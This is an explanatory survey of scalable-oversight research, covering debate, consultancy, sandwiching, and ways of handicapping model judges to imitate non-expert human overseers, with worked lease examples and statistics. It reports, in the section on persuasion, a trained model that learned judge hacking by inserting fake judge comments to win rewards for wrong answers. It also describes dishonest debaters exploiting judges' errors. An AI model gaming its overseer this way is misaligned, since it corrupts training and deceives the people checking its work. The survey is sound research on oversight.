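# Ways of weakening model judges to stand in for non-expert human overseers

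## Why experiments use a weakened model in place of a human judge

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable AI system. It is needed because of how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In a common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the ones that scored highly. The scorers' mistakes therefore affect what the model learns. If they cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, training will teach the model merely to sound truthful, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). This can happen without any intention to deceive, since a model trained on human approval might have no notion of truth apart from what people call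 the best answer, according to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019).

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these go well. In a third group, even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Scalable oversight is mostly about this third group.

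Suppose a tenant on the third floor asks an AI whether their forty-page lease allows a dog. Clause 12 lets every tenant keep one pet, but a schedule on page 38 bars dogs from all flats above the ground floor. The AI has read the lease, but it answers yes and quotes clause 12. The answer is wrong, but because the quotation is accurate, a tenant who hasn't read as far as page 38 would see nothing to object to.

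### Testing oversight where the answer is known

Oversight methods matter most where nobody has the correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had the correct labels would train on them directly and skip the judge. But without correct answers, an experimenter cannot tell whether a method led the judge to the truth or to a persuasive mistake. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. They add that the wrong answer must be plausible, the AIs must know more than the judge, a complete proof must not fit into the space allowed, and the judge must be able to check at least a few facts. The lease question qualifies if the judge can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the lease.

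The usual form of this test is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task on which the model's ability falls between those of two groups of people. In the lease case, the model is more capable than the tenant but less capable than a property lawyer. The tenant works with the model, without the lawyer's help, until satisfied with an answer, and the lawyer then marks it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a working experiment and simplified it by replacing the lawyer with an answer key. The long-run aim is a method dependable enough for the non-expert to get the right answer on the first attempt, without an expert to mark it.

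Researchers sometimes have to handicap even human participants to make them non-experts, which in these experiments means less capable than the model on a particular task. One of the two tasks that Bowman and colleagues used has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and they gave participants five minutes. They also dropped one of the five participants on each task for being too good. On the story questions, that person scored 89% without the model's help, against 49% for the other four, and beat the model's best result. A reader commenting on Cotra's post had similarly suggested taking people who could solve a task and giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts.

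In the experiment, non-experts who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did without help. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other research on human–AI collaboration found benefits that depend heavily on the task.

### Debate, consultancy and the unaided baseline

Debate is a more structured oversight method than plain conversation, which is the simplest. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's answer, and a judge decides. In the lease case, one AI argues that the dog may stay and quotes clause 12. Its opponent quotes the schedule. The first AI replies that the schedule covers only furnished flats, and the opponent quotes the line that says "all flats". The tenant, as judge, picks a winner. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on an empirical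 claim by Irving and colleagues that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, training AIs to win debates should also train them to argue honestly, but if judges believe false arguments like the one about furnished flats, it trains AIs to invent them.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. The tenant now hears only the case for the dog or only the case against it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, and they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Both answers are then equally likely to be correct at the outset, as in debate, so the accuracies of the two procedures are comparable. This assignment also makes consultancy a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert may be lying and the judge cannot verify its claims. Ordinary use is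 milder, since an assistant free to choose its answer may well be right more than half the time. Even so, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. When Michael and colleagues ran both procedures with people in every role, judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

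Neither figure means much without the unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without help from another AI. If the tenant sees only the question and two possible answers, guessing gives 50% over many such questions, and common sense about leases may give somewhat more. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that people answering two-option questions about stories they had not read scored 60% unaided and 88% after watching two AIs debate, so the debate added 28 points. Had they scored 85% unaided, the 88% would have been almost no evidence that debate helps. Michael and colleagues checked the baseline by asking judges for a probability before any argument began. In 91% of debates, the judge started between 45% and 55%.

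### Why a model takes the judge's seat

Human judgment is scarce. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, count that scarcity as part of the oversight problem, and it also limits experiments. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and about half a year to collect 413 debates and consultancies, and the pool of debaters changed during that time. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after a test phase, and used more than a thousand hours of their time. Using models as judges avoids most of this work and lets researchers revise and rerun experiments quickly, which is why Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used them in a study of about five million model calls. Even studies that recruit people get far more of their data from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026),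 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 by models.

Training requires even more judgments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems by having a weaker model judge each attempt eight times and using the share of favourable votes as the reward. A modest hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with 500 attempts each would need four million votes. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), a person deciding whether a passage answers a search query costs 10 cents and takes 30 seconds. Four million such votes would cost $400,000 and take about 33,000 hours, and training would have to wait for each batch. Model labels are much cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and machine labelling of TikTok comments, puts a human label at 8.3 cents and a label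 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about a tenth of a cent. These prices are for short, easy judgments, and a page of mathematics or a three-round debate costs more for either a person or a model to judge.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem in the original debate proposal. They suggested collecting verdicts from people, training a model to predict them, and letting that model judge most debates. Researchers could then measure how well the model matched a person by showing both the same debate. Many later experiments skipped the training on human verdicts. Khan and colleagues, for instance, prompted general-purpose chat models to act as judges. Nothing in that procedure makes the judge resemble a person, so the resemblance is an assumption that has to be tested.

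A weaker model does not need to resemble a human judge if the experiment is about models overseeing other models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think a developer might well use its previous model to judge the next one during training, and a weaker judge in an experiment is a small version of that overseer. They also caution that their judge and the model it judged have similar designs and training data, and that a gap between people and a far more capable AI may produce different kinds of failure. This caution matters when an experiment is meant to show how well people would judge.

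An unmodified strong model cannot stand in for a non-expert judge. If a judge as capable as the debaters is given the lease, it will find page 38 by itself, and its correct verdict would not show whether the debate could have helped a tenant. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues treated their results from a judge equal to the debaters as uninformative about oversight when judge and debaters saw the same material. Withholding the text may not be enough. Michael and colleagues warn that the public-domain stories in their experiment were probably in GPT-4's training data, so a model judge might answer from memory. Researchers therefore impose a handicap, meaning any restriction that makes a model judge weaker than the model it judges.

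### Human limits and the handicaps meant to copy them

The right handicap depends on what holds a non-expert back, and the tenant could fail in several ways. The tenant may lack relevant knowledge, such as the fact that a schedule can override a clause. They may lack access to the evidence because the landlord has the only full copy of the lease, or they may have little time to read it. Their working memory is limited, so by page 38 they may have forgotten a definition on page 3. Even with both passages side by side, they may not reason well enough to work out which one governs flat 9. They may also have a prior belief about the question. A tenant convinced that landlords may never forbid pets leans towards yes before hearing any argument. Finally, a speaker's fluency and confidence can persuade the tenant.

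Several of these appear on Irving and Askell's list of reasons why people give wrong answers, which includes biases, missing expertise and limited capacity for thought, especially when time is short. Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a software user who lacks either the attention or the programming knowledge to check what a model has built.

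In practice, several of a human judge's limits can contribute to the same error. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which the lay judge sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know that the judge had misunderstood the question, so never corrected the misunderstanding. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of error in the human debates their judges got wrong, often finding several per debate. In 38% of these debates the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in 8%. Judges were 84% accurate over 154 debates, so these percentages come from only about two dozen errors and are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes people make than of how often they make them.

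Researchers have five main handicaps for a model judge, each aimed at one or two of these limits.

- Hiding the source text gives the debaters a document that the judge cannot read, an arrangement known as information asymmetry, and copies a person's lack of access to the evidence.
- Using a smaller or older model creates a capability gap, a difference in skill or knowledge between judge and debaters who see the same material, and copies missing knowledge and weaker reasoning.
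- Limiting tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or memory restricts how much the judge can take in, think through or retain, and copies shortage of time and small working memory.
- Asking the model to play a non-expert relies on a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described kind of person, and copies missing knowledge without removing any from the model.
- Giving the model a person's background and beliefs puts details such as age, occupation and opinions into the prompt, and copies prior beliefs.

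None of the five directly targets openness to persuasion. Experimenters mostly accept whatever susceptibility the model already has, which can be unusual. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained their model with no critic to oppose it, it learned judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. For example, it inserted fake comments from the judge into its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, which were associated with high rewards for wrong answers. A human marker would probably not share this weakness, but would have others.

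## How to tell a human limitation from a lower score

Suppose tenants judge 100 lease disputes and get 70 right, and a deliberately weakened model also gets 70 right. The scores match, but the model may be failing for different reasons. The tenants may go wrong when a schedule at the end of the lease overrides an earlier clause, while the model miscounts notice periods. A debate that quotes the schedule would then help the tenants but not the model. Matching mean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model judge can stand in for people.

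Carro and colleagues found that people and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, were about equally accurate at judging pairs of claims about science and technology after questioning a single AI consultant. People got 48.8% correct and the model 48.0%. But a starting belief about the topic settled the model's verdict far more often than a person's. People who already held a true general belief scored 58%, and those who held a false one scored 34%. The model, whose belief the researchers had written into its prompt, scored 75% with a true belief and 21% with a false one.

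### A control with random errors

A judge with no human qualities can match people's mean accuracy. For example, reversing a model's answers at random 27.8% of the time lowers its accuracy on two-option questions from 95% to 70%. The final answer is right if the model was right and its answer stands (0.95 × 0.722 = 0.686), or if the model was wrong and the reversal corrects it (0.05 × 0.278 = 0.014).

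About 26 of this judge's 30 errors per hundred questions come from the reversals. The reversals are as common on easy questions as on hard ones, and persuasive arguments don't affect how likely they are. The random-flip control is very easy to build, so a handicap is useful for imitating human limits only if the handicapped judge resembles people more closely than the control does.

### Errors on the same questions

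Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will often agree even if their errors are independent. On a two-option question, they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A reported agreement of 60% would therefore be almost no evidence that their errors are related.

Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect:

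chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here 42 percentage points. If the two judges agree on 79% of questions, the result is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the errors are independent, 1 means that both judges fail on exactly the same questions, and a negative value means that one tends to fail where the other succeeds. The formula is Cohen's kappa. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong and named the result error consistency.

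*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which one judge copies some of another's answers and responds independently to the remaining questions. When the two judges are equally accurate, their chance-corrected agreement equals the share of copied answers, so 0.5 corresponds to copying half.

Even if all five of the original model's errors fall on questions that a 70%-accurate tenant also misses, the control agrees with the tenant only slightly more than chance would predict. The model and the tenant agree on 75% of questions before the reversals and 61% afterwards, when their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.07. A handicapped judge has to beat that figure by a clear margin.

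The same example shows why accuracy still has to match. Without the reversals, the tenant shares every error the 95%-accurate model makes, yet their chance-corrected agreement is only 0.22, because the tenant also makes many errors that the model doesn't. Klein and colleagues warn that unequal accuracies cap the measure, so a low value may reflect only the difference in skill. They recommend human data in which half the answers are correct, since the value then equals the share of copied answers whatever the model's accuracy. That advice suits tasks with many options, but on the two-option questions common in debate experiments, guessing gets half the answers right, so matching the judges' accuracies first is more practical.

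People do not all fail on the same questions either, so the target is the agreement between two people, which is well below 1. Most experience with this comparison comes from image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33, compared with 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system did no better. The two networks had an error consistency of 0.71 with each other. More recent models do better, though *LAION-C* (2025) still found values of only 0.15 to 0.45 on distorted images.

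More accurate models do not reliably make more human-like errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people at recognising objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the average error consistency between two people, 0.49. All four were recent commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the strongest models therefore made the most human-like errors on this task, which counts against the assumption that weakening a model makes it more human. However, recognising silhouettes is very different from assessing leases, and model rankings changed considerably even between the study's four visual tasks.

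Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a judge gives, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. This matters with four options, but not with two, where there is only one way to be wrong. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of students' answers. When the smallest model erred, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about half the time, and larger models did so in up to 59% of their errors. Random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%. The models therefore tended to make some of the same mistakes as students, which an accuracy score cannot show.

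These comparisons need a lot of data. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 answers per judge and an accuracy near 75%, since the measure becomes unstable when errors are rare. With 400 answers, the uncertainty still spans about 0.2. They also re-examined an earlier comparison of people with 52 image models. They found that people agreed with one another more than with models, but they could not use the data to distinguish models ranked next to each other. Debate experiments are far smaller. In the main debate condition of Carro and colleagues, 92 people judged one debate each. With 92 paired answers and 70% accuracy, independent judges could easily produce a chance-corrected agreement between about −0.2 and 0.2, so the control's 0.07 would be hard to distinguish from the value for a moderately human judge.

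### Variation from judge to judge

The ten people in the silhouette experiment ranged from 59% to 84% accurate. A simulated group of judges should vary in a similar way, and running one model repeatedly will not achieve this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 written answers three times each. One model gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.28 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Repeating the scoring measured how stable each model was, so it can't show how people differ.

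Mixing different models may not supply the missing variety. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), model judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of items graded on an ordered scale.

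The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one measure of how much two groups' score distributions differ. If you combine the groups in equal parts and draw one score at random, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the score provides about which group it came from. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, because a score then provides no information about its group, and 1 if they share no scores, because every score then identifies its group.

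Suppose ten people each judge 100 questions. Three score 50%, four score 70% and three score 90%, for a mean of 70%. Two simulated panels of ten judges have the same mean. In the uniform panel, all ten score 70%. In the varied panel, two score 50%, six score 70% and two score 90%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a panel's scores and the human scores is the average of each group's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the two groups' combined distribution. It is (0.28 + 0.51) / 2, or about 0.40 bits, for the uniform panel and about 0.03 bits for the varied panel.

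The measure treats scores of 70% and 71% as being as far apart as 70% and 90% unless the researcher groups similar scores together, and it doesn't account for which questions each judge missed. Scores also vary by chance. On a ten-question test, the scores of copies of the random-flip control would have a standard deviation of 14 points, so the copies could be mistaken for a varied group of people. On 100 questions, the standard deviation would fall to about 4.5 points.

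A model can also rank items much as people do but give them different scores. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 ranked test questions by difficulty much as students did, with a correlation of 0.87. Its difficulty estimates were still typically off by 1.9 units, on questions whose difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with each other, although strong models tended to give lower scores than people.

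The settings in which people vary most are also informative. The 21 human judges in Khan and colleagues' study differed more from one another in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some were much better than others at resisting a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. A simulated panel that matched the overall spread but varied equally in both settings would miss the variation that matters most for oversight.

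### An equal response to help

An experiment on oversight is usually about what happens when the judge gets help. The most relevant comparison therefore takes the change from the unaided baseline under each procedure, and checks whether it has the same direction and a similar size for people and for the model. The results of Carro and colleagues allow this comparison:

| Judge | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
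|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a belief in its prompt | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with no added belief | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

With a belief in its prompt, the model scored slightly lower after consultancy, about as people did. Debate raised people's scores by 16 points, but the model did not respond to it. A researcher who had tested only the model would have concluded that the choice of procedure hardly matters. The human result needs some caution, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. The gain within the debate group was statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to estimate its size precisely.

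A judge that starts with a high score may be unable to gain as much from help as people do. The people in Khan and colleagues' experiment gained 28 points from debate. GPT-5.2, with no added belief, also improved after debate, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but its starting score left room for a gain of at most 15.1 points. The control has even less room, because the reversals would hold its final score at 72.2%, a gain of 2.2 points, even if help made the underlying model perfect. Model judges also differ in how much a consultant's strength affects them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how strong its consultant was, while a smaller model followed strong and weak consultants equally.

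The net change can hide many switches in both directions. After consultancy, 20.0% of people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 22.5% switched the other way. The control would produce nearly the same figures without any persuasion. If it makes fresh random reversals before and after the consultancy, about 20% of its answers will switch in each direction. Similar rates of switching in both directions are therefore weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone. A better check is whether the switches favour the side that the consultant argued. After debate, 20.7% of people switched to the right answer and 4.4% to the wrong one, a difference that random reversals would not produce.

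### Confidence and correctness

People's confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Developers could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further review. A simulated judge's accuracy should rise similarly with its confidence. The control's accuracy cannot rise this much if the model states its confidence before some of its verdicts are reversed, because selecting its surest answers then raises accuracy from 70% to at most 72.2%.

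A lone adviser can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. After consultancy, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, but their accuracy did not improve. After debate, their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and their accuracy improved. A model judge whose confidence always tracked its accuracy would be better calibrated than these people but a worse stand-in for them, because tests using it would not reveal this danger.

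This pattern may not hold for all people and all material. Khan and colleagues' judges were slightly more confident in debate than in consultancy, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found. The human benchmark should therefore come from people who judged the same material under the same procedure as the model.

### Choosing the test to fit the experiment

No single measure can show whether a model judge is good enough. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow a distinction between kinds of validity from the social sciences. A measurement has convergent validity if it correlates with an accepted measurement of the same thing. Early studies of model judges mostly tested this by comparing model scores with human ones. A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts something else that matters, which in oversight research is usually how much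 a procedure would help people. Model scores can agree with human scores without predicting this. Chehbouni and colleagues add that human ratings are often inconsistent, which makes them an unreliable standard.

If the aim is to find out which of two procedures is better for people, the model judge's accuracy needs to differ between them in the same direction as people's would. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that their model judges' accuracy differed between debate and consultancy on text tasks. Applying that finding to people requires evidence that their accuracy would differ in the same direction, but the models' absolute scores could be wrong without affecting the conclusion. If the aim is to estimate how often human overseers would be right, both the absolute scores and the variation between judges matter, since a developer may end up with an unusually gullible overseer.

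Training requires more of the judge. The random-flip control would suit a study of whether training tolerates noisy rewards. On average it approves 72% of the answers that the original model would accept and 28% of those that model would reject, so better answers still earn more and the noise averages out over many votes. Human errors do not average out if many people fall for the same false argument, and a model in training can learn to produce that argument. An experiment on judge hacking therefore needs a judge with the same exploitable weaknesses as people, including ones that ordinary debates rarely expose. Error consistency on a fixed set of questions is limited evidence that a judge has those weaknesses. Carro and colleagues similarly say that their results, from debates in which the AIs argued for assigned statements, describe how judges cope on average, not how they would cope with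 an opponent searching for the claims most likely to fool them.

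## Hiding the source text from the judge

Hiding the source text turns a capable model into a non-expert without changing the model. In the lease case, the tenant has never seen the lease and listens to two people who have. According to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, researchers up to 2024 had mainly studied debate between models with the text hidden from the judge. Their own hidden-text results favoured debate over the unaided baseline for all but their weakest judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used this setup to compare debating strategies.

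### A debate about a story the judge cannot read

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, and most are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that nobody could answer by skimming. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. If most of them failed but readers with no time limit succeeded, the question went into a hard set, which makes up half of the test. On a sample of the hard set, the majority answer of three readers with no time limit was right 89% of the time.

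Khan and colleagues turned these questions into debates in four steps.

1. They kept a hard question only if every unhurried reader had answered it correctly and found it unambiguous. They then cut the four options to two: the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.
2. Two copies of the same model read the whole story, and each argued for the answer assigned to it. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round, so a full transcript never exceeded 900 words.
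3. The debaters put their quotations between tags. A program stripped punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story and searched for an exact match. It labelled the quotation verified if it found one and unverified if it did not.
4. The judge read the question, the two answers and the transcript, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations, and chose an answer.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a QuALITY question about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped several people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers for both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer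 took this as a sign of bounty hunters, who would want their captives intact. The other pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that absence, but an opponent who had found a mention would have quoted it, so the lack of such a quotation gives the judge of a debate some evidence.

An exact match shows only that the words are in the text. If a lease says "Tenants may keep a dog only with written consent", the fragment "Tenants may keep a dog" passes the check. The program also doesn't check claims outside quotation marks. The check still matters a great deal. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue but not quote, model judges became less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Model judges were also told to distrust unverified quotations, but sometimes believed them anyway.

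### From ninety seconds with the story to none

The earliest human studies restricted access to the text without removing it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers unlimited time to study a question and its two answers, then 90 seconds with the entire story. During the 90 seconds, workers saw the story alone, the story with excerpts hired writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with both the excerpts and a short argument for each answer. Clicking an excerpt took them to its place in the story. When the time ran out, everything disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

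The excerpts raised workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting one. On these, workers scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts added, and 72% with excerpts and arguments added. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues allowed five minutes per judgment, again with the story available, and added counter-arguments. They used sixteen judges picked for their accuracy in a pilot. These judges scored 74.8% with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the judges gave fewer answers, but the arguments still did not help.

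Michael and colleagues took the story away altogether. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. An unlimited debate would eventually have revealed the whole story, so every extra round cost the judge points:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who gives the right answer an 80% probability gains from another round only if that round raises the probability to about 83%. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, yet judges reached 84% accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

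Debate may have started to work because judges no longer had the text, but Michael and colleagues changed other things too. They recruited experienced debaters, let judges question them, and compared debate with consultancy instead of with reading alone. Removing the story also gave judges more room to improve, because they began close to 50%, while people in the two earlier studies scored between 68% and 75% without any arguments. Hiding the text was not enough by itself, since debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. People judged 78% of those debates and 80% of those consultancies correctly. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did.

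### People and models under the same handicap

Khan and colleagues applied the handicap to both kinds of judge, using models for all the debaters.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figure for people who had the story comes from Pang and colleagues. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

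The model gained 28 points from debate, as much as people did. Both did best with debate, worse with consultancy and worst without help. A researcher who wanted to know only which procedure works better on this task would have reached the right answer using the model.

The equal size of the gains is weaker evidence. The human judges' unaided score comes from a separate run on 24 questions, none of which appeared in the 47-question debate test. If all the judges, rather than half, had answered one of those 24 questions correctly, that score would have risen by two points. The model's scores come from 47 questions, so sampling error alone could shift each by as much as 7 points.

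Equal gains can also be different shares of the possible improvement. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between the model's unaided score and its score with the story. For people, it closed 97% of the gap if their ceiling is 89%, and 70% if their ceiling is 100%. The difference between people and the model was clearer with consultancy, which added 18 points for people and 6 for the model. A study with only model judges would have greatly understated how much people can gain from questioning one unreliable adviser.

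People and models also seem to find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues asked people to judge debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Ratings from model judges implied that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates, but people's results with the two were very similar. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate reduced models' accuracy but did not change people's.

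### Questions the judge can answer anyway

The handicap leaks if a judge can answer some questions with neither the story nor a debate. Suppose this is true of a share *k* of the questions, and the judge guesses on the rest. With two options, half of the guesses are right:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

An unaided accuracy of 60% therefore implies *k* is 20%. For a guessing success rate of *c*, the general formula is *k* = (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*). *CLADE* (2026) applies this correction to a small model that picked the right disease for a drug from five options 25.1% of the time, and concludes that the model knew only about 6% of the answers.

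The same formula makes QuALITY results comparable between studies that used two answer options and studies that used four. Pang and colleagues trained a language model, DeBERTaV3-large, to answer from the question and options alone. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without the source text but included its title and author in each question.

| Judge without the text | Options | Accuracy | Implied *k* |
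|---|---|---|---|
| People, strictest hard questions | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Khan and colleagues' model judge, strictest hard questions | 2 | 48% | about 0 |
| DeBERTaV3-large, hard set | 4 | 38.2% | 18% |
| DeBERTaV3-large, all questions | 4 | 43.3% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, all questions | 4 | 44.8% | 26% |
| GPT-4, all questions | 4 | 51.3% | 35% |

People and the model both gained 28 points, but correcting for leakage makes the human gain larger. If people already knew 20% of the answers and didn't abandon any of them during the debate, they must have been right on 85% of the remaining questions to reach 88% overall (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.88). On those remaining questions, debate raised their accuracy from 50% to 85%, a gain of 35 points. The model shows no measurable leakage, so its gain stays at 28 points.

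Some of the leakage comes from clues in the wording. The people in these experiments had almost certainly not read the stories, most of which date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so any advantage over guessing came from the question and the options. DeBERTaV3-large probably relied on clues too, because it had trained on questions about other stories. Clues can help a model a lot if it has learned to use them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown neither the image nor the question scored 51% on a ten-option test about images, which implies a *k* of 46%.

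The other source is memory, which affects models far more than people. *Memorization* (2025) notes that Project Gutenberg was in the training data of Meta's earlier Llama models, and that a model is more likely to memorise a book that exists in many copies. Judges should therefore remember obscure magazine stories less well than famous novels. An experiment in *Synthetic continued pretraining* supports this. Further training on the QuALITY texts themselves left Llama 3 8B slightly worse at answering questions about them, while training on a much larger body of model-written discussion of the same texts raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, or from a *k* of 19% to 42%. A story that many people have summarised and discussed is therefore a poor choice for this handicap.

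The estimate of *k* depends on how people guess. Khan and colleagues deliberately kept the most tempting wrong answer, so a judge with no knowledge might be right less than half the time. If guesses succeed only 45% of the time, *k* is 27% for people, who scored 60%, and 5% for the model, which scored 48%. A slight lean towards the right answer on every question would also produce the 60%, so *k* need not describe a distinct group of known questions. An unaided test also misses anything the judge remembers only when a debater quotes the story. Testing the judge on stories written after its training ended would help to separate memory from clues, because any leakage that remains must come from clues.

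### Whether quotation does all the work

A more basic objection is that the judge lacks a document, not the ability to understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call such a judge "artificially" limited and argue that future AI systems will surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to information. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access is the only difference in their experiment. Their model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so it had little trouble understanding it. A tenant who has never seen page 38 may need only the relevant line from the schedule, but one who has both passages and cannot work out which governs flat 9 needs an explanation. A hidden-text experiment provides little evidence about whether debate would supply a good one.

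Several results suggest that debate helps judges mainly through quotations. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, because free prose helped the side with the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. These results fit the 2022 finding that excerpts helped people but arguments did not.

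Yet relevant passages do not guarantee the right answer. Pang and colleagues used the correct answer to pick the most relevant sentences, up to 300 words, and gave them to several models. The best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read the full text. The researchers concluded that the questions require reasoning over the whole passage, but models from 2021 were weak at reading comprehension and might have struggled with any excerpt.

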